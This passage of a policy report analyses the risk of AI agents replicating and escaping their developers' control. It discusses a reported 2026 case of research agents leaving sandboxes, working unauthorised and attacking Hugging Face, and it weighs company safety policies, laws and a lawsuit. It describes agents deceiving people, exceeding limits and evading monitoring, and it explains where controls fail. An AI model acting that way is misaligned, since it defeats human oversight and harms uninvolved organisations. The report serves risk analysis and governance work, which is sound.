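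Pistillo and colleagues use "bounded loss of control" for events that could do great damage but that people can still contain. They write that the first real incidents happened in 2026 and that all of them began in internal deployment. The agents AISI was testing in July do not fit this pattern well, because a government institute was running them. The attack on Hugging Face does fit, because most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so there was no customer to block and no product to withdraw. LawAI, a think tank that studies AI and the law, points out that the attack did real harm to an uninvolved company before the models had even completed internal testing.

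METR had assessed this kind of risk a few months earlier in its *Frontier Risk Report* for February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they used them. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. It judged that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

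METR's findings on skill help explain why the agents could start extra copies but not keep them running. When progress was easy to check, the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. Starting copies is mostly an engineering problem, but keeping them running while a company's security staff search for them also requires those weaker skills.

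METR was judging what agents could do and might be motivated to do. It did not report finding a rogue deployment that had survived outside a company's control. Its evidence of motive came mostly from agents that deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish a task, which is weaker than evidence of a plan to escape. But METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

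The events of July are broadly consistent with its assessment. OpenAI's agents did unauthorised work for weeks, but they could not withstand the company's slow effort to stop them once it began. METR's reassuring finding applied to cases where a company investigates or makes shutdown a priority, so it is less reassuring when the company has not noticed that anything is wrong.

A developer can apply some of the same controls to its own agents. It can cap their computing time, restrict their tools and cut the power to their machines. In some ways it has more control over these agents than over a released model, because it owns or rents the computers and has no outside customers to consider. But if an agent copied its weights to a stranger's machine, the developer would have no more control over that copy than if it had released the model.

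### Preventing the first escape

Supporters of deployment controls can reply that a copy can get beyond the developer's reach only by escaping, and that good controls make the first escape unlikely. OpenAI's tests give this some support, because a model with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and harness compromised infrastructure far less often. If hosted models rarely attempt an escape and controls stop most attempts, the combined risk could be very small.

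But these controls have to succeed every time. Suppose they stop 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts. If agents make 10,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The calculation shows that to judge a control, developers need to know both how often agents make such attempts and what share of them the control stops. So far, agents seem to make very few, but that number could grow as companies run more agents.

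Prevention works best for a hosted model in ordinary public use. Developers sometimes remove safeguards for internal tests, as OpenAI did for ExploitGym, and published weights are already outside the developer's control.

### Large models and data centres

A second reply is that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, can stop a model running on their machines even if its developer has lost control of the weights. The largest models still need data centres, and O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2023 that most AI systems ran on large clusters belonging to such companies. O'Brien and colleagues compare stopping a model this way with shutting down the servers behind illegal drug websites, whose operators are often anonymous.

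Cloud companies might also find suspicious models before anyone reports them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest identity checks for customers who rent large amounts of computing power, such as new customers who rent more than 1,000 chips for three months. That threshold might catch someone running a model for huge numbers of users, but it would miss a small replicator. A thousand 80-gigabyte GPUs could hold the weights of 76 copies of a one-terabyte model, at 13 GPUs per copy, or run 1,000 copies of Qwen3.6-27B, at one GPU per copy.

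A much lower threshold would include many ordinary businesses, so cloud companies would also need other signs, such as reports of attacks coming from a rented server. And they cannot switch off a GPU server in a customer's own building.

The largest models need data centres, which gives defenders a useful point of control, but this control is much weaker over models that fit on one or two GPUs.

### Defences that do not depend on the developer

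Network defences can stop a worm after the developer's controls have failed. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) make the general case for several layers of defence in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, so that safety never depends on one layer. Nuclear power and aviation also use layered defences, because failures there are serious, the systems are complex and nobody can foresee every fault.

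Ee and colleagues illustrate the idea with an accident in January 1961, when an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One began its detonation process. It had four safety mechanisms, but the fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two others, so only a single switch prevented a nuclear explosion.

The Goldsboro bomb had four safety mechanisms, but one accident defeated three of them. The five deployment corrections have a similar weakness, because they all depend on the model running where the developer can control access to it. If the weights are successfully transferred elsewhere, nearly all five fail at once. Patches, separated networks and intrusion detection on other people's computers would still work, because they do not depend on who made the model or where it runs.

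These outside defences might still stop a worm after it left the developer's computers. But they do not make deployment controls sufficient, since they matter most when those controls have failed. They also vary widely. A bank may notice an intruder within hours, while the accounting firm may have nobody watching its network.

### Work that deployment controls cannot replace

Testing has to begin before a company uses a model internally, because internal use is when agents first get access to the company's real systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

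A single test before internal use would not be enough either, because the model and its surroundings keep changing. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous outside assessment of how developers use their models internally, including what permissions their agents have. METR likewise thinks regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising than assessments of a single model at its public release.

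The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test of dangerous skills, so such tests need strong isolation. Passing a test is also limited evidence that a model is safe. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

Developers also have to protect the weights themselves, because limits on a hosted model are mostly ineffective once someone else can run it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep control over access to their models and pay particular attention to partner companies that hold copies of the weights. If a partner runs the model on its own servers, the developer needs an agreement that the partner will also shut it down in an emergency. A developer that plans to publish its weights has to test the model first, because it cannot recall the weights if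 it finds a problem later.

If agents had sound goals, all the other safeguards would matter less. An agent that stops at the limits of its task will not start a rogue deployment just because it can. No company can yet guarantee that its agents will behave this way. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that an agent with flawed goals could pass those goals on to later models if it helps train them. At Anthropic, AI agents led under 1% of AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August.

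Even if a developer gives its own agents sound goals, a criminal could still build a worm around an open-weight model. Stopping that worm would depend on cloud companies, internet providers and the owners of the machines it tries to infect. An accounting firm, for example, could replace reused passwords and move its cameras to a separate network without knowing which model the worm used or who made it.

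## What company policies and laws require

The owner of a network can try to keep a worm out, but the developer decides whether a model is safe enough to train, use internally or release. Leading developers have published safety policies that explain how they will decide this. Anthropic based the original version of its policy on if-then commitments, which required the company to add stronger safeguards if a model reached a certain level of a dangerous ability (Anthropic, 2026). Companies call such a level a capability threshold.

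Self-replication was one of the first abilities for which AI companies' safety policies set a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives autonomous replication as an example of the thresholds in use in August 2024, alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI no longer treat it as a threshold, and Google DeepMind has reorganised the part of its policy that dealt with autonomy.

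| Date | Company | Treatment of self-replication or autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Replication triggers stronger safeguards |
| 2023 | OpenAI | Replication is part of "Model Autonomy", a tracked category |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Autonomy is one of the policy's risk domains |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Replication becomes a checkpoint that prompts more testing |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | The policy centres on misuse and deceptive alignment |
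| April 2025 | OpenAI | Replication becomes a research category with no threshold |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Replication has no threshold or checkpoint |

### Anthropic's trigger and checkpoint

Under Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, a model that reached the threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) would have needed "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) safeguards. These include stricter protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights.

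In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the trigger with a checkpoint. If a model reached it, the company would test the model further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards, but would not automatically have to apply them. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It made the change because it later concluded that these abilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not call for ASL-3.

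The checkpoint went in version 3.0, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic did not discuss replication when it announced the rewrite, but it gave three general reasons for moving away from fixed thresholds:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but slower and more realistic studies gave ambiguous results.
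- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was not currently possible.

Anthropic argues that pausing while its competitors continue could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. It therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations if others don't.

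The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI that automates research. The fourth comes closest to addressing the risk of an escaping agent. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". It applies only if these systems could also plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

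An agent that smuggled Anthropic's best model out of the company might meet that description. A small model that spread between poorly secured servers probably would not, because nobody would rely on it or trust it with anything sensitive.

Anthropic's policy covers some internal use of its models. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months, and the report must include any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model the company has analysed publicly, Anthropic must publish an analysis of it within 30 days. Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by employees and AI systems. These records could reveal an unauthorised copy of a model while it was still on the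 company's own machines.

### OpenAI's research category

OpenAI's 2023 policy, the *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (copied in the AGORA database), allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing it only if that risk was "high" or lower. The policy covered replication under its Model Autonomy category.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split that category into three. AI self-improvement remained a tracked category, so it has thresholds, and a model that crosses them needs specified safeguards. Autonomous replication and adaptation became a research category, as did long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI studies the abilities in research categories and develops tests for them, but does not give them their own thresholds. The only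 response the framework lists for replication is to make it a tracked category.

OpenAI defines autonomous replication and adaptation as a model's ability to "survive, replicate, resist shutdown", gather resources to keep running and grow, and carry out illegal activities. Together these must amount to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The definition applies whether the model is instructed to act or does so on its own initiative. It excludes cases where the model also uses an ability from one of the tracked categories.

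For OpenAI to make a risk a tracked category, the risk has to meet five criteria: the path to harm is plausible, the ability can be measured, the outcome would be severe, that outcome was out of reach with the tools of 2021, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that its threat models for replication and long-range autonomy were not yet mature enough. The AI Security Institute published its RepliBench tests the same month, so measurement was becoming less of an obstacle.

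The exclusion in OpenAI's definition matters a great deal for worms. A model that breaks into computers in order to spread is using a cybersecurity ability, so the cybersecurity thresholds apply to it instead:

- **High.** The model can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. OpenAI then needs safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and safeguards against misalignment before it uses the model internally on a large scale.
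- **Critical.** The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

These thresholds cover the most capable AI hackers better than they cover less skilled models that can still replicate. The Toronto worm and the agents that Air and colleagues tested spread by exploiting known flaws and careless settings in weak targets. A small model might therefore spread across badly secured machines without being able to break into a hardened one. It would also fall outside the definition of autonomous replication unless it could cause severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

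The framework warned of the kind of failure that happened at OpenAI in July 2026. It stated that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past sandboxes and monitoring, and so "compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". After the break-in at Hugging Face, experts quoted by Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, thought the models involved might already have crossed one of OpenAI's red lines.

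In August the company reported preliminary evidence that a different model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to this evidence and to the break-in by stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release and keeping its largest planned training run on hold. Some Astra training and testing continued in environments that met stricter security rules, while many other Astra workloads remained paused.

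OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. The new system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers.

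A response within an hour would be far faster than OpenAI's response in July. It could interrupt the theft of a very large model, but might come too late to stop the theft of one small enough to copy in minutes. OpenAI said it would revise its Preparedness Framework to bring the new safeguards together.

### Google DeepMind's focus on human control

AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) lists autonomy as one of the original policy's domains, along with biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. According to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), the second version dealt with two broad kinds of risk, misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals but does not.

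Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, focuses more on whether a model can escape oversight than on what it can do with a copy of itself. It describes an approach for detecting when models might develop a "baseline instrumental reasoning ability", at which point they could undermine human control if the company took no further precautions. Google DeepMind called such thresholds "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and did not tie them to explicit rules about how much risk it would accept.

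Google DeepMind also extended part of its policy to internal use. In a passage quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, the company says that deploying models with advanced machine-learning research skills internally on a large scale can be risky even if it never releases them.

The latest version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework found for this report is 3.1, released on 17 April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, reports that it merges misalignment with machine-learning research and adds a second kind of threshold, called Tracked Capability Levels. The analysis rates the new version as an improvement but criticises it for relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

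A threshold based on whether an AI system escapes oversight works for an agent that spreads on its own initiative. It is less useful when a criminal runs an open-weight model, because the criminal wants the model to spread and has no reason to oversee it.

### Lower priority while ability rose

Anthropic's first change and OpenAI's reclassification both came while success rates on the AI Security Institute's simplified replication tasks were rising steeply. Critics could argue from this timing that companies relax a threshold as their models approach it.

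In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI's reasoning about replication. As he reads the framework, replication is worrying enough only if someone can identify a particular harm that would come with it. He thinks it is a mistake to defend only against dangers that people can describe in detail, especially with autonomous systems. Kinniment and colleagues had also worried in 2023 about how unpredictable such systems would be.

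Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over the 2025 changes, with some praising OpenAI for clearer risk categories and more attention to emerging threats such as autonomous replication. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new attention to misalignment inside the company. But it found the safeguards vague about how much assurance they had to provide, and concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment.

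There is a good argument for Anthropic's 2024 decision, since a model that can install itself on a server someone has given it may be no more dangerous than an ordinary program, and ASL-3 safeguards are expensive. The timing of the two companies' changes also does not show why they made them. But if the original threshold was too low, Anthropic could have raised it instead of removing the checkpoint. The new threshold could have been, for example, the ability to break into machines and spread across them without help. Eight months after the removal, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman warned that small models might be months away from spreading across household devices.

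Companies can also change these policies whenever they choose. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, and its board approved the changes. Competition puts pressure on companies to relax their thresholds, which is a reason to write some of the requirements into law.

### California's transparency law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports. It applies mainly to the largest developers of the most advanced models, who must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, along with the results of their assessments. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53* adds that they must publish a transparency report before releasing a powerful new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within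 15 days, or within 24 hours in urgent cases.

An analysis of the bill reproduced by California Compute (2025) gives the definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
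- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

An AI worm could fall under the second or third of these if it did enough damage. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion, so a similar worm would be close to the threshold. A slow worm that only stole computing time might stay well below it.

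The definition covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so internal use counts. It doesn't distinguish between hosted and open-weight models, so a large developer that plans to publish its weights has to consider what the model might do after release, although incidents will be harder to detect once other people are running copies.

The duty to report incidents is narrower than the duty to assess risks. Under the law, a loss of control is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. No one is known to have been hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so loss of control alone would not have required OpenAI to report it.

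SB 53 requires companies to explain how they manage risks, but it also lets them set their own thresholds, including the point at which an ability to self-replicate becomes unacceptable. Anthropic could remove replication from its Responsible Scaling Policy because it meets the law's requirements through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes as covering sabotage, loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons.

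*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that transparency of this kind is not enough. Anthropic, one of the companies the group wants to regulate, has reached a similar conclusion. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* names loss of control as a growing risk and calls for governments to do more than require disclosure.

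### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect their models against theft, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. A company can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that it complies.

Companies now include loss of control among the risks they address in published frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the European term "systemic risk" and sets out levels of risk for loss of control, cyberattacks, weapons and harmful manipulation. It also describes how the company investigates critical safety incidents and reports them to outside bodies. Anthropic lists the European code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the measures that lead developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk.

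Publishing a model's weights does not exempt it from the European duties if the model is capable enough to pose a systemic risk. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. It is less clear whether it applies to a model that a company uses only for its own research, perhaps outside Europe. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model of that kind.

### California's case against OpenAI

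On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its internal tests. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) names the defendants as the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law.

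California's main allegation about safeguards is that OpenAI protects the models it sells but deliberately leaves out or removes the same protections during training and experiments. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the attorney general's view that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". The state also accuses the company of ignoring signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had left their sandboxes. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

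Other allegations concern OpenAI's honesty. According to the complaint, the company told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

Smalley also quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. The company points to its technical report, the independent investigation it commissioned, and its stronger safeguards. Incidents at Anthropic and Meta support its claim that the problem is widespread, but they are not evidence against the allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its own safety practices.

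Removing some safeguards can be reasonable in a test of dangerous skills, because testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. The complaint about isolation and monitoring is stronger, because OpenAI could have kept both in place without weakening the test. The company acknowledges in its own account that its monitoring had gaps.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also wants the company to return money it obtained improperly, give up related profits, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and held both defendants responsible, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count violations in other ways, but orders about how OpenAI runs its tests would probably affect the company more than penalties of that size.

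The case could also establish whether older, general laws apply to unreleased models. If the state wins, other developers would have a reason to secure their internal tests even where no AI law specifies how.

### Minimum measures for automated AI research

Some researchers had proposed more specific requirements for internal use before these incidents. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents the results of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and policymaking. Two of the paper's contributors, Xudong Pan and Min Yang, also worked on the Fudan University replication tests.

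The workshop set deadlines according to what AI agents can do. The first comes when agents automate most of a company's internal research and engineering. A company has reached this point if losing its agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers would. The workshop recommends that by then, the company's staff should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models, even if agents do much of that work. The company should also be able to detect agents that seriously misuse its computing power.

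That second measure applies directly to rogue deployments. Clymer and colleagues describe agents that receive computing power for an experiment and instead use it to work on copying themselves to new machines. They recommend monitoring, limits on how much computing each experiment can use, and a plan for restricting or shutting down suspicious agents. These protections should be designed to work even if the agents try to defeat them, unless the company has strong evidence that it can trust the agents. OpenAI's agents did unauthorised work for two months in 2026, and this measure might have exposed them much earlier.

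The other deadline comes when agents can rapidly improve AI systems, for example within a year, to the point where they could cause a catastrophe, with little human help and limited computing power. By then, companies should quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally. This would go further than SB 53's incident reports because companies would report risks even if no one had been hurt.

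Companies should also have security strong enough to stop people from stealing a model's weights and to stop AI systems from copying out their own. Clymer and colleagues worry that an escaped system might be fairly harmless at first but become extremely dangerous after months or years of improving itself. A threshold based only on the damage a model could do on the day it escaped would miss this possibility.

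These deadlines are not legally binding, and the workshop described them as tools for communication rather than triggers for action. Clymer and colleagues estimated that most of the necessary safety practices would take more than two years to prepare. A company that started when they published the proposals in 2025 would not have most of these practices ready until 2027 or later.
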